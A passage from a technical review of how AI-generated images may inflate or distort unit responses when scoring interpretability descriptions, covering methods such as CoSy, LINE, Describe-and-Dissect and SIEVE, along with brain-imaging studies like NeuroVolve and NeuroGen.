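| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | FLUX.1-dev | text and photograph | 57% | 0.20 |

(ADE20K is another collection of annotated scenes.)

Sen Sarma and colleagues also report far more lopsided results, which deserve less weight. When they looked only at units that a photograph had driven to at least 80% of their maximum, the photograph produced a stronger response than its SDXL counterpart in 96% of pairs. But a photograph picked for an extreme response will produce a stronger one than almost any other picture, generated or not. In their own control experiment, which compared the photographs with medium-quality JPEG copies, units with a matching label responded about equally to both versions, yet the copies fell short by 0.41 on average in the comparison restricted to extreme responses. Another of their tests counts how many of the units strongly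 activated by the photograph stay strongly activated by the generated image, so the generated image can at most match the photograph.

The drops in the table don't have this problem. The JPEG result makes it unlikely that mild loss of image quality explains them, but missing objects might. Although the prompts match the photographs, a generator given a long list of objects may leave some out or make them tiny, and a bathtub unit has little to respond to if there is no bathtub. The SDXL prompt also specifies an "interior", even though several units have outdoor labels such as "snowy mountain" and "skyscraper".

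On ADE20K, giving the generator the photograph removed 70% of the drop with Stable Diffusion and about 80% with FLUX. This is consistent with the idea that the arrangement of objects matters more than any general flaw in generated images, but images made this way also keep more of the original's texture. On SUN2012, the drop was larger with the photograph than without it, and Sen Sarma and colleagues noticed distortions there, especially in low-resolution photographs.

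This doesn't contradict the slight inflation of classifier outputs. A close-up of one mug is easy to generate and shows the unit a large, central object, whereas a furnished room gives the generator many chances to make mistakes. But the evidence does show that inflation can't be assumed for hidden units, and that generated images of crowded scenes may understate a unit's response, so that a correct description fails. The most important comparison for CoSy, between hidden units' responses to images generated from single-object prompts and to photographs of the same object, remains untested.

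A suitable design exists for sparse-autoencoder features. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) generates images from the captions of photographs and records the features' activity on both the photographs and the generated images. It uses the features to find concepts that generators misrepresent, so it tests the generator rather than the features. A stronger response to the generated images from a feature for handles could mean that the generator draws too many handles or that it draws each one too clearly, and only the latter would be inflation in the sense used here. No study seems to have used such pairs to test whether generated images make a feature's description seem more accurate than it is, and none seems to have repeated the CoSy comparison across guidance scales.

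Researchers now routinely use generated images to score descriptions of units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures the share of generated images that push a unit above the threshold for its top 1% of responses. Any inflation of responses to generated images would raise that share, since a small increase can move many images past a fixed threshold.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) and *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) add a measure based on real images. Both use SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to rate how well each image matches a unit's description, and then correlate the ratings with the unit's responses. The measure does not compare generated and photographed images of the same concept, but the results in *LINE* show how much can depend on the choice of test.

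Zaigrajew and colleagues scored 100 hidden units per network. Their table gives correlations on real images and allows a comparison of two existing methods, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect captions the image regions that activate a unit most, then has a language model summarise the captions.

| Network and training photographs | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
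|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

CLIP-Dissect wins every comparison on generated images and loses every comparison on real ones. The first loss is too narrow to mean much, and the table omits the study's two transformers because a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on them. Generated images may inflate CLIP-Dissect's scores, because its descriptions are single words that a generator can turn into clean, typical pictures. But the two tests also use different measures. AUC measures whether images of the concept activate the unit more than assorted controls do, while the correlation covers the whole range of real images, most of which have nothing to do with the description. The correlation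 also depends on SigLIP, which may judge longer phrases better than single words. Scoring the same descriptions by AUC on photographs would separate these explanations, at least for words with enough labelled photographs.

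## Methods that search for a description with generated images

CoSy uses generated images to score descriptions produced by other methods. Some methods use generated images earlier, to choose the description itself. They generate images from several candidate phrases and keep the phrase whose images activate the unit most strongly. If the generator produces exaggerated images, it can change which description the unit gets, as well as how good that description looks.

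### Choosing among five phrases

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which starts from the photographs and crops that activate a unit most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model now long out of date, condenses captions of these images into five candidate phrases. Stable Diffusion then draws ten images from each phrase, and the program ranks all 50 by the unit's response.

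The program orders the phrases by how highly their best five images rank. The first phrase gets 4 points, the second gets 3, and the last gets none. The program then multiplies each phrase's points by the average CLIP similarity between its images and the unit's top photographs, and chooses the phrase with the highest product as the description.

The similarity is meant as a check against natural images, but a weak one. A phrase with 3 points outscores one with 4 only if its images are more than a third more similar to the photographs, which should be unusual when all five phrases summarise the same photographs. Bai and colleagues also tried two scoring rules without the similarity. Volunteers rated the descriptions from all three rules on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.04.

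A phrase can also win when half of its images leave the unit inactive, because the five images with the lowest activations don't count. Winning is therefore poor evidence that the described concept is sufficient to activate the unit.

Bai and colleagues tested the selection step by comparing the full method with a version that takes the first candidate. Raters judged how well the descriptions of 200 hidden units in a ResNet-50 fitted each unit's top photographs. The average rating was 3.84 without selection and 3.97 with it. If these ratings varied as much as those in the paper's larger study, the gain is about two standard errors at most, so selection probably helps a little.

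The method always returns a phrase, even for a unit that has no clear preference. In a network trained on satellite images, the most common concept in the last block was "fishing", which was assigned to 42% of the units. Removing all of those units did not change the accuracy for any class. Bai and colleagues conclude that the units are irrelevant to the task. Removing units that hardly respond to satellite images would also leave the accuracy unchanged, and the method would still label those units with the best of five bad phrases.

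### A loop that proposes new phrases

LINE (Zaigrajew et al., 2026) uses the unit's responses to decide which phrase to try next. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it first averages the unit's responses to 50 photographs. It puts the five class names with the highest averages on a scoreboard, along with five chosen at random. SDXL then generates five images for each name, and the unit's average response to them becomes the name's score.

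Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then takes the scoreboard as input and generates a new phrase of one to three words, which is also scored. After ten rounds, the model generates one more phrase meant to summarize the three best. The description is the highest-scoring of up to 21 phrases, each scored on five generated images. The image prompt specifies a realistic photo with a random camera angle and lighting, which should make the images somewhat more varied. The paper doesn't seem to give a guidance scale.

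Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for one unit of a scene-recognition network. "Pool table" had the highest initial score at 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round, Llama generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No later phrase scored close to that, so "weightlifting" became the label. The label omits pool tables, even though "pool table" had the second-highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to pursue its best candidate and neglect other things the unit may respond to.

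After photographs help choose the starting names, the search relies entirely on generated images. LINE uses fixed random seeds, so a given phrase always produces the same five pictures. When Llama proposed "dumbbell" again in round eight, the score was 0.72 again. A phrase whose five pictures happen to score high therefore keeps that score for the rest of the search.

The search also comes close to optimising MAD, one of the benchmark's own scores. For a given unit, the control images fix the average that MAD subtracts and the standard deviation it divides by, so on any one set of images the phrase with the highest average response also has the highest MAD. Zaigrajew and colleagues say they designed their score to align with CoSy. They chose the average over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum and stops distinguishing between phrases.

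### Agents and direct optimisation

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a vision-language model that designs its own experiments on a unit using a set of tools. The tools retrieve the photographs that activate the unit most, generate images from prompts, edit existing images, and summarise the results. MAIA has no fixed scoring rule, and the model chooses what to try next and when to stop based on the unit's responses.

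They tested MAIA on trained networks and on artificial units with known preferences, and report that its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. These results are from 2024, when the agent ran on an early version of GPT-4 with vision, but the design is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels units with a MAIA agent that has the same kinds of tools. Its instructions recommend small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and the agent must give its conclusion after 25 rounds.

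An agent like this can check its ideas in ways that LINE can't, for example by editing a photograph or comparing its generated images with the unit's top photographs. But it isn't required to run these checks, and it can just as easily try prompts until one produces a striking response. Giving the agent more freedom also makes it harder to tell how many descriptions it effectively tried.

Other methods, such as *DiG-IN* (Augustin and colleagues, 2024), change the generation process itself to raise the unit's response. Two related methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, use gradients to optimise the prompt given to a diffusion model. The unit's response influences the image most directly in these methods, so exaggeration is part of the aim. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with DiffExplainer and DEXTER on units of an ImageNet classifier. LINE's images produced stronger responses than DEXTER's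 on average, but often weaker ones than DiffExplainer's. They attribute DiffExplainer's high responses to artefacts that look like noise to people. A search limited to ordinary phrases avoids most of these artefacts because it can't adjust individual pixels.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose ten phrases describe a unit equally well, and the unit's true average response to the images of each phrase is 10. The program sees only five images per phrase, so each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A typical set of ten scores, in order, would be

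$$8.5,\ 9.0,\ 9.3,\ 9.6,\ 9.9,\ 10.1,\ 10.4,\ 10.7,\ 11.0,\ 11.5$$

The program keeps the phrase that scored 11.5, although it is no better than the others and its score would average 10 with new images. Trying more phrases raises the top score further, to an average of about 11.9 for the best of 21. Using 50 images per phrase instead of five would reduce the excess for the best of ten from 1.5 to about 0.5.

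This would happen even with a perfect generator. Real generators add a bias that differs from phrase to phrase. Suppose that photographs matching each of the ten phrases produce an average response of 10, but the generator raises or lowers the average for each phrase by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 1. The search then favours phrases whose five images scored high by chance and phrases whose average the generator raises. The table shows the average score the winning phrase would get in different tests, assuming normal distributions.

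| Images used to score the winning phrase | Average score |
|---|---|
| The images that selected it | 12.2 |
| New images from the same generator | 11.1 |
| Images from a second generator, whose exaggerations correlate 0.5 with the first's | 10.5 |
| New photographs | 10.0 |

Testing a description on images generated from new seeds corrects for lucky samples in the search, but the new images are just as exaggerated. Testing it with a second generator removes only the exaggeration specific to the first. The two may share much of their exaggeration, since generators are trained on similar web images and use similar guidance.

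Testing on photographs that played no part in the search avoids both problems, but many phrases have no labelled photographs, which was the original problem. Photographs also can't separate things that usually appear together. If a researcher compares several finalist phrases on the same photographs and reports the best result, a smaller selection effect returns.

Selection also favours phrases for which the generator produces similar images. Suppose nine phrases produce five independent images each, and the tenth produces the same image five times. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in the tenth phrase's score, so its standard deviation is about 2.2 times that of the others. The repetitive phrase then wins about 26% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten varied equally. It also comes last more often, but the search discards low-scoring phrases. New seeds won't reveal the problem if the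 generator produces the same image at every seed.

In one of LINE's published examples, the winning phrase for a unit of the ResNet-50 trained on scenes was "miniskirt", which scored 1.28, just ahead of "washbasin" at about 1.22. CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't use generated images, labelled the same unit "bathroom". On CoSy, "bathroom" got an AUC of 0.97 and "miniskirt" got 0.88. The unit may respond to both, but with five images per phrase, a gap of 0.06 is weak evidence for choosing "miniskirt" over "washbasin".

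The published examples also give the 99th percentile of each unit's responses to natural images. The "geyser" unit's average response to generated geysers was 3.77, above its 99th percentile of 2.23. The "miniskirt" unit's average response to generated miniskirts was below its 99th percentile of 1.57. Only one ImageNet photograph in a thousand shows a geyser, so if the label is right, most geyser photographs should also be above the 99th percentile. Without the average response to geyser photographs, the comparison can't show inflation, let alone a superstimulus.

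### How much of LINE's gain survives

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran tests that correspond roughly to the last three rows of the table. CoSy generates its own images, so its scores don't depend on images that happened to score well during the search. But it also uses SDXL, so any exaggeration by SDXL can still affect the scores. To check this, they repeated the search with FLUX.1-dev and again scored the resulting descriptions on CoSy with SDXL. The average MAD fell from 3.71 to 3.41 and the average AUC from 0.95 to 0.93, with drops in all six networks. The descriptions found with FLUX still scored above the best rival method on average, so most of LINE's lead doesn't depend on sharing a generator with the test. This comparison would not detect exaggeration common to SDXL and FLUX.

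The third test is the SigLIP correlation on real images. The next table uses this test and CoSy's AUC to compare the full search with a version that stops at the initial scoreboard and takes the best of its ten class names.

| Network and training photographs | AUC, initial names | AUC, full search | Correlation, initial names | Correlation, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
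| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3, LVD-1689M | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

On generated images, the search improves the score for every network. On real images, it improves the score for three networks and lowers it for the other three, and the overall average rises only from 0.045 to 0.047. One explanation is that the search may mainly find phrases that SDXL draws well. Another is that the correlation covers a unit's whole range of responses, while the search looks only for strong ones, so the correlation could miss a real improvement at the top of the range. Zaigrajew and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that a different scoring rule might work better in practice.

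Joining the three best phrases with "AND" raised the average correlation on real images from 0.047 to 0.072, but raised the AUC only from 0.95 to 0.96. This also supports the idea that the best phrase alone leaves out too much, since the second and third phrases evidently contain information about the unit that the generated-image test barely detects.

### Verification by discarding the failures

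*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that first drops units without a clear preference by comparing the 99th percentile of each unit's responses with the median. For each remaining unit, SIEVE takes the 20 photographs with the strongest responses, crops them to the active region, and groups the crops by appearance. CLIP matches each group to phrases from a fixed list. SIEVE then generates images from each phrase and measures the activation rate, which is the share of these images whose responses exceed the unit's top-1% threshold.

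Generating images from a description and testing them on the unit can catch bad descriptions. For one unit in a ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the top photographs, but only 26% of the images generated from the first phrase passed the threshold, compared with 98% for the second.

The overall figures are harder to interpret because SIEVE discards every phrase whose activation rate is below the average, then recomputes the average from the rest. This raises the average whether or not the discarded phrases were wrong. If four phrases have rates of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the average is 75%, and dropping the two below it gives 85%. For ResNet-50, filtering raised the average rate from 72.9% to 86.3%. CLIP-Dissect reached 57.9%, apparently without filtering. The paper's claim of rates about 1.5 times those of the best earlier method therefore compares a filtered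 set of phrases with a full one. Before filtering, the ratio was about 1.26, and part of that advantage may come from leaving out difficult units.

Output units are a fairer test because their labels are known. Verification raised the semantic similarity between SIEVE's descriptions and the class names from 0.419 to 0.455, which is good evidence that filtering with generated images removes some wrong descriptions. But CLIP-Dissect scored 0.446 on the same measure without generating images. The two methods score almost the same on output units but very differently on hidden units tested with generated images. Some of that difference may be real, because hidden units are harder to describe, but inflation and selection can also distort the scores most in that test.

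Bai and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ResNet-50's output units. Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions had a similarity of 0.459 to the class names, compared with 0.279 for MILAN's. To test descriptions of hidden units, they took each class in three other photo collections, found the hidden unit whose description was closest to the class name, and measured how well its response picked out photographs of that class.

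| Photographs | AUC, MILAN | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Places365 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Describe-and-Dissect's scores are well above chance, so its descriptions of how the units respond to photographs are at least partly accurate. The scores are lower than the 0.85 that Zaigrajew and colleagues measured with generated images for the same method and type of network. This gap doesn't show that generated images inflate the score, because the closest description was often only a rough match for the class and CIFAR's photographs are tiny, which could also have lowered the scores.

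### Separating what photographs join

The main argument for generating images is that photographs can mislead too. For example, photographs of anglers holding tench can make a unit that detects hands look like one that detects tench. Bai and colleagues argue that new images are needed to distinguish a unit that detects a concept from one that responds to something that often appears with it in photographs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* likewise argues that a description based on a limited set of photographs needs an experiment to confirm it.

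Suppose a researcher generates four sets of images and gets these average responses from the unit:

| | Hands | No hands |
|---|---|---|
| **Fish** | 7 | 2 |
| **No fish** | 7 | 1 |

The unit responds to hands. Photographs would rarely fill all four cells, but a generator can fill them in minutes. The conclusion also holds if the generator exaggerates a fair amount. Unusually clear hands may inflate the difference of 5 or 6, but a unit that ignores hands would still show no difference. Comparing sets is much safer than relying on a high average for one phrase.

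The generated images must show what the prompts ask for. A generator told to draw a tench without an angler may add one anyway, or change the background as well as the hands. Some subjects are also unlike those it usually draws. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's generated pictures differed from the real ones in viewpoint and texture, and the average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

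Editing a photograph keeps more of the natural image. MAIA has a tool for this. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent, built on MAIA's code, that also has one. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object named in LINE's description from photographs that strongly activated the unit. For the units labelled "volcano" and "steam train", the response fell almost to zero in the examples they show. In other cases the editor left the object in place or altered something else.

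They also found that the editor sometimes changed the photograph's resolution, which could lower the response on its own and make a wrong description look right. A simple control would be to have the editor remove a different object from the same photograph and measure how much the response falls.

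## Generated images shown to human and monkey visual systems

An image classifier and an image generator have often learned from the same photographs, so the classifier may respond strongly to a generated image because of quirks the two share. The human visual system didn't learn from ImageNet, so it is a useful independent check. Neuroscientists also make such images to find out what a brain region or a single neuron responds to.

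However, many of these studies report responses predicted by an encoding model, a network trained to predict the brain's response to an image, without showing the images to any human or monkey. Encoding models usually build on the features of an ordinary vision network, so they have the same problem of shared shortcuts, which only measured responses avoid.

### How NeuroVolve makes its images

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate images that raise or lower the response of a chosen brain region. The first version, from December 2025, relied on predicted responses. A revised version adds an experiment with people in a scanner.

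NeuroVolve starts from a photograph, which a vision-language network called BLIP-2 converts into 16 lists of 768 numbers. An encoding model predicts the region's response from these numbers. It was trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The program adjusts the numbers step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. A diffusion model then generates an image from the adjusted numbers, with an empty text prompt and a guidance scale of 7.5.

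The scanning experiment targeted the amygdala, a deep brain structure that is central to emotion and not mainly visual. Chen and colleagues ranked 72,000 photographs by predicted amygdala response and took the 65 highest, the 65 lowest and the 65 closest to zero. They then used NeuroVolve to make two images from each near-zero photograph, one to raise the response and one to lower it. They used a second encoding model, which played no part in the optimisation, to decide when to stop and which of five candidate images to keep. Most of the "high" images show faces with strong expressions, while most of the "low" ones show buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures.

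Seven people took part, but Chen and colleagues excluded one who moved too much. The other six each saw all 325 images twice during functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity.

The generated high images produced stronger amygdala responses than the near-zero photographs they started from, but not stronger than the 65 top photographs. Responses to the generated low images didn't differ significantly from responses to the near-zero photographs or the lowest-ranked ones.

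The result shows no sign of a superstimulus, but it is compatible with inflation. The top photographs are fewer than one in a thousand of the full set, so a generated face could merely equal them and still produce a much stronger response than an ordinary photograph of a face. The experiment had no set of ordinary face photographs for comparison.

### The same gain for faces and for buildings

Chen and colleagues also compared generated images with photographs across 378 brain regions. The two kinds of image had broadly similar effects, but responses to them differed in 78 regions for the high sets and 84 for the low sets. In both comparisons, the mid-level visual areas V4, V8 and V3CD responded more strongly to the generated images, while the MT+ complex, a group of areas associated with motion, responded more strongly to the photographs.

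The table shows examples from the left hemisphere. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, and positive values mean a stronger response to the generated images. The last two columns give the same differences in standard deviations of the responses to individual images, calculated by multiplying each t-value by $\sqrt{2/65}$.

| Area | t, high sets | t, low sets | Difference in s.d., high sets | Difference in s.d., low sets |
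|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 2.97 | 6.05 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| V8 | 3.85 | 5.10 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| V3CD | 3.85 | 4.38 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MST (part of MT+) | −5.48 | −7.76 | −0.96 | −1.36 |

(These responses are averages over six people, which removes some noise. The differences would be smaller relative to the spread in one person's responses.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that the bright colours and textures of the generated images may explain the gains in V4, V8 and V3CD. The V4 results support this, because the gain was larger for generated buildings than for generated faces. If V4 had responded to the generated faces because they were exaggerated faces, the gain should have disappeared for buildings. The same generator and procedure produced both sets, so the most likely cause is the style of the images, meaning properties that the generator produces regardless of subject.

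Subject may matter as well as style, because the V4 gain is about twice as large for the low sets, a difference of roughly two standard errors. Both generated sets also started from the same 65 photographs, and the early stopping rule favoured images that still resembled them, so some of the shared gain could come from leftover content. Showing people the images that the generator produces from those photographs before any optimisation would separate the effect of the generator from that of the optimisation.

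Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap in the MT+ complex arises because the photographs show whole bodies, several people and ongoing actions more often than the generated images do. This explanation fits the high sets better than the low sets, where the gap is wider even though the photographs mostly show outdoor transport scenes. Photographs of vehicles may suggest movement better than generated images of vehicles do, but the experiment didn't test this.

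In a generate-and-compare test with normally distributed responses, a style effect of this size (0.52 to 1.06 standard deviations) would produce an AUC of 0.64 to 0.77, even if the description had nothing to do with the unit. Kopf and colleagues found no such shift with random labels, but they tested only classifier outputs. Hidden units that respond to colour or texture, as V4 does, could behave differently.

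### Faces, bodies and words

Some members of the same team had already compared generated images with photographs in brain regions that respond most strongly to a particular category. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used NeuroGen, which combines an encoding model with the image generator BigGAN-deep. They set the generator to favour realistic images over varied ones, as truncation does.

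Gu and colleagues targeted three regions. FFA1 responds most strongly to faces, EBA to bodies, and VWFA1 to written words. For each region, they took the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 and generated 40 images to maximise the predicted response. They also included 40 photographs and 40 generated images with average predicted responses for each region. Six people then viewed all 480 images in a scanner.

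In all three regions, images meant to produce strong responses produced stronger ones than images meant to produce average responses. The generated images and the top photographs produced similar responses in FFA1 and EBA, but the photographs produced stronger ones in VWFA1. Gu and colleagues think this may be because BigGAN-deep can't generate legible text. It produced speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible markings, while the photographs showed things like road signs. A test based on these generated images would give "words" too low a score as a description of VWFA1, even though the description is correct.

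In a second session, the same six people saw images chosen or generated for their own FFA1, using an encoding model fitted to each person. The table compares the two sessions for five face regions, ordered from early to late in face processing. The last column gives the measured response to generated images minus the response to photographs, in units of about one standard deviation of a region's responses.

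| Region | First session | Second session, generated minus photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | no significant difference | −0.020 |
| FFA1 (target) | no significant difference | −0.045 |
| FFA2 | no significant difference | −0.077 (significant) |
| mTLfaces | photographs stronger | −0.005 |
| aTLfaces | generated images stronger | 0.103 (significant) |

Only aTLfaces, at the front of the temporal lobe, favoured the generated images in both sessions. Gu and colleagues suggest that the generated faces are more novel and may demand more attention. But the photographs may not have been especially effective at activating aTLfaces. They had been chosen for FFA1, and in the first session the top photographs didn't produce significantly stronger responses in aTLfaces than the average photographs did. The same was true of FBA1, a body region and the only other region that favoured the generated images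 in that session.

### Predictions favour generated images more

The first version of *NeuroVolve* reports that, for visual regions such as FFA, predicted responses to generated images consistently exceed those to photographs. According to the revised version, this kind of comparison isn't an independent test, because the same encoding model both picks the best images and scores them. Amygdala responses measured in the scanner showed no such advantage, though the amygdala is harder to predict than these visual regions.

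Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, report a much larger effect. They optimised an image directly, without a generator, to raise an encoding model's prediction for FFA. The prediction for the optimised image was 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph. They call this a super-stimulus effect, but one portrait is a much weaker baseline than the best image in a large natural set. They also describe such images as adversarial. Nobody measured a brain's response to the image, so it may exploit the encoding model without having any unusual effect on people.

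Optimised images are also purer examples of a region's preferred category. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language network to sort images into faces, bodies, scenes and text. The table gives the percentage of images that matched the target region's category, averaged over the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

| Set of 100 images per person | Faces (FFA) | Bodies (EBA) | Scenes (PPA) | Text (mfs-words) |
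|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest measured responses | 45.5 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 34.6 |
| Photographs with the highest predicted responses | 60.0 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 50.0 |
| Generated images with the highest predicted responses | 84.8 | 70.9 | 97.9 | 76.8 |

For faces and text, the generated images are much purer than either set of photographs. But the photographs chosen by predicted response are also purer than those chosen by measured response, probably in part because measurement noise lets some unrelated photographs into the latter set. The encoding model may also simplify the region's preference, turning one with many exceptions into a plain preference for faces.

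In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) used an encoding model to steer a diffusion model towards images predicted to activate face-preferring brain areas. For two participants, a network classified 61% and 68% of the top 100 generated images as faces, compared with 40% and 45% of the top 100 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs by measured response and the generated images by predicted response, so part of the gap may come from this difference in selection.

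### Single neurons in monkeys

The diffusion studies of monkeys cited here also rely on predictions. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) trained encoding models on recordings of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. Its method works like classifier guidance, except that each denoising step follows one neuron's predicted response instead of a classifier's confidence.

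A strength setting controls how far a generated image may depart from natural ones. At the lowest setting Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried, the images look fairly natural, and each neuron's predicted response is about the same as for its best ImageNet photograph. They picked the best of three images for each neuron, using the same model that had guided the image generation. They state that they haven't verified the results in living animals.

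They built two types of encoding model and tested strongly optimised images on both. The first type predicted an average response of 11.76 to images optimised for a separately trained copy of the same type, but only 5.50 to images optimised for the other type. For the second type, the averages were 10.56 and 6.53. Much of the predicted response was therefore specific to the type of model, and a real neuron might not respond as either type predicts.

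*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that interpretability researchers use, because it generates images from a written description of each neuron. The researchers studied 205 neurons in macaque V4 and 438 in V1, an early visual area that responds to edges. They used an encoding model, which they call a digital twin, to pick the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted response for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, captioned these photographs, condensed the captions into a description, and wrote prompts from it. Imagen 4.0 then generated images from the prompts.

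The digital twin predicted that, for 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best generated image would produce a response above the 95th percentile for natural images. This image was chosen by searching over images, rotations, sizes and positions. The same search with random photographs reached that level for only 8.8% of the neurons. Lad and colleagues call tests on real neurons an essential next step.

The random photographs control for the search but not for the style of generated images. Images generated from another neuron's description would control for both. Lad and colleagues have indirect evidence against a general style effect, because they also wrote descriptions of what suppresses a neuron. For 97.6% of the 166 V4 neurons they tested this way, the best image generated from such a description had a predicted response below the 5th percentile. A style that raised every response would have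 made such low predictions less likely. In the *NeuroVolve* experiment, measured V4 responses rose whatever the images depicted, whereas here the predicted responses rose or fell with the description. The comparison is loose because *NeuroVolve* measured a whole human region, while Lad and colleagues predicted the responses of single monkey neurons.

The high success rate doesn't show inflation. Lad and colleagues note that an image above the 95th percentile may still produce a weaker response than the 15 photographs the description was based on. They also warn that the vision networks and the generator learned from images much like ImageNet's, so part of the success may come from shared biases.

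### Images without a brain target

Researchers optimised most of these images for a brain region or neuron, so the images can't show what guidance alone does to a plain prompt such as "coffee mug". NeuroVolve used strong guidance, but every image also came from a search for a high or low response. NeuroGen used a GAN. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues guided their images with a neuron's predicted response instead of a prompt. Lad and colleagues used ordinary prompts, but kept the best image from a search.

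*Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images* (Chen, Gilbert and colleagues, 2024) compares brain responses to photographs and to generated images that were not designed to target a brain response. In a scanner, 28 people viewed photographs from a standard collection of emotional pictures and generated counterparts to them. Both kinds of image activated higher visual areas and parts of the brain's emotion network. A program trained to recognise emotional categories from early visual areas' responses to one kind of image could also recognise them from responses to the other.

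These preliminary results suggest that the two kinds of image produce similar patterns of activity. They don't rule out inflation, because responses can grow stronger while their pattern stays the same. Testing for inflation would require comparing the strength of the responses.

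## What exaggeration does to claims of selectivity and sufficiency

The one-dimensional mug example, in which the unit's response is a single number $x$, gives a rough idea of how much guidance can change a description's scores. Photographed mugs have a mean response of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the tilted density, mugs made at $g = 5$ have a mean of 2.38 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The control images are pictures in general, with an assumed mean of 0 and variance of 5.

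### From responses to scores

The difference between a random mug's response and a random control's is normally distributed, and AUC is the probability that it is positive. Its mean is the mugs' mean $\mu$, because the controls average 0, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. This gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+5}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt5}$$

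where $\sigma$ is the mugs' standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For photographs, $2/\sqrt6$ is 0.82 and the AUC is 0.79. For guided mugs, $2.38/\sqrt{5.24}$ is 1.04 and the AUC is 0.85. MAD rises from 0.89 to 1.06.

Neither score directly measures whether mugs are sufficient to activate the unit, because that depends on what counts as a strong response. Suppose a response is strong if it exceeds 80% of the control responses. The threshold is then 1.88, which is 0.84 control standard deviations above 0. This is just below the photographs' mean, so 55% of photographed mugs pass, and 1.02 standard deviations below the guided mugs' mean, so 85% of those pass. A stricter threshold, the controls' 95th percentile, is 3.68. This is 1.68 standard deviations above the photographs' mean and 2.66 above the guided mugs' mean, so 4.7% of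 photographed mugs and 0.4% of guided mugs pass.

| Mug images | Mean | S.d. | AUC | MAD | Above the controls' 80th percentile | Above their 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 55% | 4.7% |
| Narrowed only | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 60% | 0.03% |
| Shifted only | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 69% | 9.7% |
| Guided, tilted density | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 85% | 0.4% |
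| Guided, deterministic sampler | 2.75 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 100% | 0% |

(The last row uses the exact solution for a sampler with perfect predictions, also at $g = 5$.)

Guidance can therefore make the same description look more or less sufficient than it is, depending on the threshold. At the lower threshold, a tester would conclude that most mugs activate the unit, when only about half of real ones do. At the higher threshold, the tester would see almost no strong responses, although about one real mug in 21 produces one. At a threshold of 2.74, around the controls' 89th percentile, generated and real mugs pass at the same rate, 23%.

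Narrowing the spread of the concept images pushes the share of them that pass the threshold towards 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the threshold their mean lies. It also raises AUC a little, but leaves MAD unchanged because MAD doesn't depend on how much the concept images vary.

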